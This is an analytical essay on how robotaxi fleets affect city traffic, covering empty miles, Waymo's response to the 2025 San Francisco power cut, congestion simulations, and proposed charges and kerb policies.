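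Parking may matter more than the difference between the fleets. The study estimates that Waymo's cars in California spend 58% of their waiting time parked, and that each percentage-point drop in that share would increase empty miles by 1.5%. If they could park for only 33% of their waiting time, they would drive 37% more empty miles. According to the study's figures, reported by Streetsblog NYC, 2,000 robotaxis would drive 293,800 miles a day. All of those miles would be extra traffic if the robotaxis replaced no existing taxi trips. If they replaced existing trips mile for mile, the extra traffic would be about 38,000 miles, based on the two ratios. Parking for only 25% of their waiting time would add roughly another 62,000 miles.

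Even the 58% is uncertain. Abdelhalim writes in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* that, according to public information, none of the waiting took place in designated parking spaces. A car standing at an ordinary kerb might count as parked in one calculation and not in the other. Companies claim confidentiality for most of what they report, so the public versions are heavily redacted.

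In reply, a Waymo spokesman told Streetsblog NYC that the company's empty driving is decreasing, and that it would never replace New York's whole fleet, since it has about 3,500 cars nationwide and the city has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. A smaller fleet adds less traffic in total, but each trip adds just as much. Waymo's trips in California grew by an average of 15% a month over the period that Abdelhalim studied, so the fleet's current size is a poor guide to its future size.

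The other part is more persuasive. Fleisher, a policy manager at Waymo, argues in Streetsblog USA's *We Have More in Common With Urbanists Than You Might Think* (2026) that the study wrongly treats California as if it were as dense as New York. A car travels less far to its next rider where riders are close together. The study's comparison varied both the city and the kind of driver, and human drivers elsewhere also have empty shares above 40%. Much of the difference between 0.71 and 0.49 may therefore come from differences between California and New York. But density also makes parking scarce, which would increase empty miles by the study's estimate.

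### Less delay or more driving

Regional forecasts seem to disagree about whether autonomous vehicles will make traffic better or worse. Southern Methodist University's *Autonomous vehicles could potentially cut DFW congestion* describes a simulation of 2045 traffic in Dallas-Fort Worth, Texas, by engineers at the university and elsewhere. In the simulation, traffic delay fell by 33% when every car was driverless, with no new lanes. The benefit was smaller when a quarter or half of the cars were driverless.

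Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly, of the University of Texas at Arlington, combined the results of earlier studies and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Lopez (2026), in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*, reports an average increase in driving of 5.95%, with 5.3% for shared vehicles and 6.9% for others.

These findings can both be true, because one is about delay and the other is about miles. Traffic engineers often assume that the delay on each mile of road grows with the fourth power of the ratio of traffic to capacity. The table shows how delay per mile would change under that rule.

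| | Same traffic | 6% more traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Same capacity | No change | 26% more delay |
| 11% more capacity | 34% less delay | 17% less delay |

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the model should include. The SMU team expects driverless cars to travel more smoothly and in better coordination, which lets a road carry more of them. Long safety gaps or ordinary adaptive cruise control could cancel that benefit.

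The studies that Naz and Mattingly combined focus on how much people would travel. According to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026), people may take new trips if they can read or use a phone on the way, give up the train for a cheap ride, or move further from work because a long commute becomes bearable. Engineers call this extra travel induced driving. The SMU team tested a future in which people lived further out, and the total time vehicles spent on the road still fell by at least 19% when all cars were driverless. But in that scenario jobs moved outwards along with homes, and commutes would get longer if only the homes moved.

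SMU's description of its scenarios includes no empty trips. Mondal, Ruiz Juri and Bhat added them to another model of Dallas-Fort Worth, in which 40% of vehicles were autonomous and ride-hailing made up 4% of travel. The empty trips added 22 million vehicle miles and significantly worsened congestion.

William Riggs, the professor who documented Waymo's assertive driving, objects to most of this literature. In *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?* (2026), he points out that the studies in Naz and Mattingly's review are mainly simulations. They assume that automation makes travel cheaper and less tiresome, and more driving follows almost directly from that assumption. He contrasts them with the record of Waymo's fleet, whose share of empty driving fell from about 63% to about 44%.

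The criticism of the simulations is fair, though it applies equally to SMU's. Waymo's record does not show whether robotaxis induce more driving, because a fleet could fill its cars better by attracting people who used to take the bus. Surveys asking riders what they would otherwise have done would be better evidence. Timing also matters for a city deciding what to do now, because a small fleet adds empty miles from its first day, while the largest reduction in delay in the SMU simulation required all other drivers to have given up driving.

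### A cautious stop, multiplied by a fleet

Empty miles build up gradually, but a robotaxi fleet can also obstruct a city within an hour. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can safely proceed, and waits for the answer. This caused no notable trouble until about 5 pm, when the number of requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which Waymo acknowledges contributed to congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

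During those eleven hours, the cars made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, for a total of at least 53 hours. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops caused by other drivers and ordinary congestion, so it overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, and the company knows of two cars that emergency workers moved.

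Waiting is easy to defend for a single car, because its passenger loses only a minute or two, whereas a mistake at a dark junction could injure somebody. An example with invented numbers shows what changes when hundreds of cars follow the same policy. Suppose remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute, and each car drives for ten minutes between requests. A fleet of 200 cars makes 20 requests a minute and gets prompt answers. A fleet of 800 would make 80 a minute, so a queue grows until only 400 cars are moving and the other 400 are standing at junctions, each waiting about ten minutes for an answer. Quadrupling the fleet therefore only doubles the number of cars moving.

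Human drivers also hesitate at dark signals, but they don't all depend on the same office for an answer. A planner that scores only its own car's trajectory cannot account for how many identical cars have stopped at the same time. To keep its streets clear, a city would need to constrain the whole fleet. For example, a car might have to leave the traffic lane, if it safely could, after waiting 30 seconds for an answer, or the company might have to withdraw cars once the queue for help reached a certain length.

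Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need less help. These are sensible fixes for this failure, but a faulty map or a mobile network failure could still stop many cars at once. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator's current rulemaking. But the regulator's measure counts each stop separately, so a hundred stops in one evening would count the same as a hundred spread over a month, even though only the first could close a district to ambulances.

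### Writing down what a city wants

A city that wanted to judge a fleet as a planner judges a trajectory could write an objective function of its own:

city score = *w*_A × access − *w*_D × delay − *w*_I × injuries − *w*_E × emissions + *w*_T × transit − *w*_S × street space

| Term | What it could measure | How a robotaxi fleet could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | How many places people can reach in a given time and at a price they can afford | Gives people who cannot drive another way to travel |
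| Delay | Time that everybody on the road loses | Adds empty cars and occasional blockages |
| Injuries | People killed or seriously hurt | Depends on whose driving it replaces |
| Emissions | Exhaust, and dust from brakes and tyres | Replaces petrol cars, but electric cars still produce dust |
| Transit | How often buses and trains run | May take away the passengers who pay for them |
| Street space | Kerb and lane that vehicles occupy | Needs somewhere to wait, but may reduce private parking |

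Different organisations would set these weights differently, so they could accept the same list of terms and still disagree about whether to admit a fleet. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in NYC* focuses mainly on extra driving, lost transit riders and competition for the kerb. NYU Rudin Center's *AVs in NYC* lists equity, safety and sustainability among its goals, and favours shared rides and as few vehicle miles as possible. Waymo's Fleisher emphasises safety and accessibility.

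The quantities can also be uncertain. Robotaxis would mainly replace professional drivers in New York, and Open Plans reports that the city's for-hire cars are 14 times safer than its average driver. Waymo's national rate of crashes with injuries was about 67% below that of these cars, but its rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody was one and a half times theirs. Severe crashes are rare and New York's traffic is often slow, so the higher rate may reflect chance or the city's streets more than the driving. Open Plans says that the mileage is too small for a firm conclusion, so New York can't yet be sure whether robotaxis would improve the injuries term.

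The transit term can make a fleet that is good for every one of its riders bad for the city. Suppose that 4,000 people a day use a bus that comes every ten minutes, and 400 of them switch to robotaxis, each saving eight minutes. With less money from fares, the transit agency runs the bus every twelve minutes, so the 3,600 people who still use it wait a minute longer on average. The people who switched save 3,200 minutes in total and the others lose 3,600. (These numbers are invented, and a bus that was overcrowded might improve when some passengers left.)

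Each term adds up effects on different people, so the distribution of those effects also matters. Suppose that a company has 8,000 riders a day in the city centre and 2,000 in an outer district with few buses. If its empty cars wait in the centre, a car takes 3 minutes to reach a rider there and 15 minutes to reach one in the outer district. If it spreads the cars out, the times are 5 and 8 minutes. Keeping the cars in the centre gives a lower total waiting time, 54,000 minutes a day against 56,000. But spreading them out is better if a minute of waiting in the outer district counts for more than about 1.14 minutes in the centre. A council might well give it that weight, since people there have fewer other ways to travel.

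### A charge for each empty mile

Fleisher points out that Waymo owns its cars and so pays for every empty mile, whereas Uber and Lyft leave that cost to their drivers. This gives Waymo an incentive to drive less, but it pays only for electricity, wear and its own risk, not for the time that people lose behind its cars. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and the usual remedy is to charge for it.

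Millard-Ball's *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (2019) put the running cost of an electric car at $0.13 a kilometre, or about 21 cents a mile. The other numbers in this example are invented. Driving one more empty mile towards likely customers earns the company 50 cents in extra fares. On a busy street at 5 pm, that mile delays other people by a total of two minutes, worth 67 cents at $20 an hour, and adds 13 cents' worth of pollution and danger. On a quiet street at night, the same mile costs other people 10 cents.

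| | Busy street | Quiet street |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fares | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Running cost | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| Company's gain without a charge | $0.29 | $0.29 |
| Cost to other people | $0.80 | $0.10 |
| Gain after everybody's costs | −$0.51 | $0.19 |

Without a charge, the company drives the extra mile on both streets. With a charge equal to the cost to other people, it drives the extra mile only on the quiet street. A flat charge of 80 cents everywhere would also prevent the useful mile at night, so the charge should vary with place and time. If a company paid 80 cents for each of its 2.9 empty miles per trip and passed the full amount on to riders, the average fare would rise by $2.32. Some riders would hardly notice the increase, but others might stay home.

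A robotaxi delays the bus behind it just as much with a passenger as without one, so strictly the charge should apply to both occupied and empty miles, and to private cars too. Companies would still try to avoid empty miles first, because nobody pays a fare for them. A charge on robotaxis alone would send riders to human-driven cars, which drive nearly as many empty miles.

Cities already use parking fees to discourage driving, but a car that can drive itself does not have to park. Millard-Ball calculated what privately owned autonomous cars would do after dropping people off in downtown San Francisco. Drivers who paid for parking there paid an average of $2.94 an hour. Cruising in an electric car would cost $1.98 an hour at the ordinary afternoon speed of 14 kilometres an hour, and $0.48 an hour at 2 kilometres an hour. Because slower driving costs less per hour, owners could save money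 by having their cars cruise in congested areas.

He tested this in a traffic simulation in which each cruising car turned into the slowest street at every junction, with a few exceptions to prevent complete gridlock. The cars' speed had fallen below 2 kilometres an hour by the time 4,000 were cruising, which is fewer than 15% of the number that park downtown at the busiest time. Cruising was the cheapest option for 40% of trips. Millard-Ball estimated that vehicle travel to, from and within downtown would more than double because parking would cost so much less.

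Millard-Ball calls this an illustration of the scale of the problem, not a prediction. It applies less directly to robotaxis, since a car stuck in a jam it helped create can't reach its next customer. But a fleet large enough for rush hour has many idle cars at midday, and he expects a cost-minimising owner to have them cruise or look for free parking.

Millard-Ball proposes two charges, one for time on the street (whether moving or parked) and one for distance or energy, and suggests a possible surcharge for empty cars. If parking costs $4 an hour and cruising costs $0.48, a charge of $3.52 for each hour on the street removes the advantage of cruising. A charge per mile alone would not work as well. At 14 kilometres an hour, about 23 cents a mile would make cruising as expensive as parking. But a car that slowed to 2 kilometres an hour would be charged only 29 cents an hour, for a total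 cost of 77 cents, and would add more to congestion.

In his article for the Eno Center, Abdelhalim proposes a fee per mile for commercial fleets because electric robotaxis pay no fuel tax. He estimates that petrol cars covering the 66.7 million miles that Waymo drove commercially in California in 2025 would have paid over $2.7 million in fuel tax. A fee at that rate, about 4 cents a mile, would help pay for road repairs but would hardly discourage a company from using the roads.

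### What cities may do

In California, cities have limited control over robotaxis. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles decides where and in what conditions driverless cars may operate, and its Public Utilities Commission authorises companies to carry passengers in them. San Francisco therefore cannot license only the fleets that score well on an objective the city has written. It would probably also need the state's permission to charge robotaxis by the mile. Airport authorities set their own terms through permits and contracts.

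Cities control much of the kerb. Fleisher wants them to create permits that let robotaxis wait there, as taxis do at stands. He cites a study by researchers in Berkeley and Irvine in which waiting at the kerb, combined with moving cars to off-street lots when demand was low, reduced empty miles by more than 60%. He also says that a space used this way could bring local businesses eight to ten times as many potential customers as one used to store private cars.

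Streetsblog San Francisco's *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (2026) replies that Waymo funded the study, and that robotaxis may already wait in empty spaces if they follow the same parking rules and pay the same fees as everybody else. The comparison with private parking also favours robotaxis, because a city could use the same kerb for a bus lane, a cycle lane or deliveries. A permit could still be useful if it had a price and limited how many cars could wait. Waymo says it already keeps to one waiting car on each side of a block, but it could drop this voluntary limit at any time, and its competitors aren't bound by it.

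New York has more tools. It already charges drivers to enter the most congested part of Manhattan, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani created an Office of Curb Management in 2026. The city council commissioned a report from the traffic analyst Charles Komanoff, who proposed charging ride-hailing companies for the time their cars spend empty in Manhattan. Komanoff finished the report in March 2020, but the council held it back during the pandemic, and a slow federal review of the congestion charge delayed it further. So even a city with unusually wide powers may have to wait for another government before it can charge for the use of its streets.

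A city that has the power to issue licences can also use them to obtain information. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* recommends requiring companies to share their data and compare their safety with that of professional drivers before they may operate. These requirements would cost the companies little compared with a charge, and a city could not set the charge properly without the information.

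### The case against a single optimum

There are good reasons to doubt that any city has one best fleet policy. Residents disagree about the weights, and majority votes on them may form a cycle in which every option loses to another. Some interests are also hard to include in a weighted sum. For example, a city would have to protect a wheelchair user's need for a clear route to the pavement with a constraint. Forecasts are poor, as the two models of Dallas-Fort Worth show. An official responsible for a score will also tend to neglect whatever it omits, much as some planners trained on NAVSIM's score failed to account for the direction of traffic.

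Cities can't avoid setting weights, because every policy implies some. A city that lets robotaxis wait at the kerb for free has decided that nobody has a better use for the space, and one that doesn't charge for empty miles gives no weight to the delay they cause. Fleisher accepts this point when he writes that the real question is how many empty miles people will accept in exchange for the benefits. If a city makes its weights explicit, residents can at least see what it has assumed about them and object.

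This reply shows that cities make trade-offs, but not that those trade-offs fit one formula. Different officials chose the parking fees, the bus budget and the speed limits at different times, and the weights implied by one decision may contradict those implied by another. Finding such a contradiction is useful because the city may be spending a lot to save a minute of travel in one place while declining to spend a little to save a minute elsewhere. The city can correct this without agreeing on every weight.

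Many decisions need only a rough weight. Suppose the results from Austin applied to Waymo's cars and riders now wait five minutes. Parking between trips would save 0.7 empty miles per trip and add 0.9 minutes to the wait. It would be worthwhile if an empty mile did more harm than 1.3 minutes of waiting, or about 43 cents at $20 an hour. In the invented example, an empty mile on the busy street costs other people 80 cents. Council members who put that cost between 50 cents and $2 could all vote to make robotaxis park in the centre during the rush hour. The same members could let the cars cruise on the quiet street, where the cost is 10 cents.
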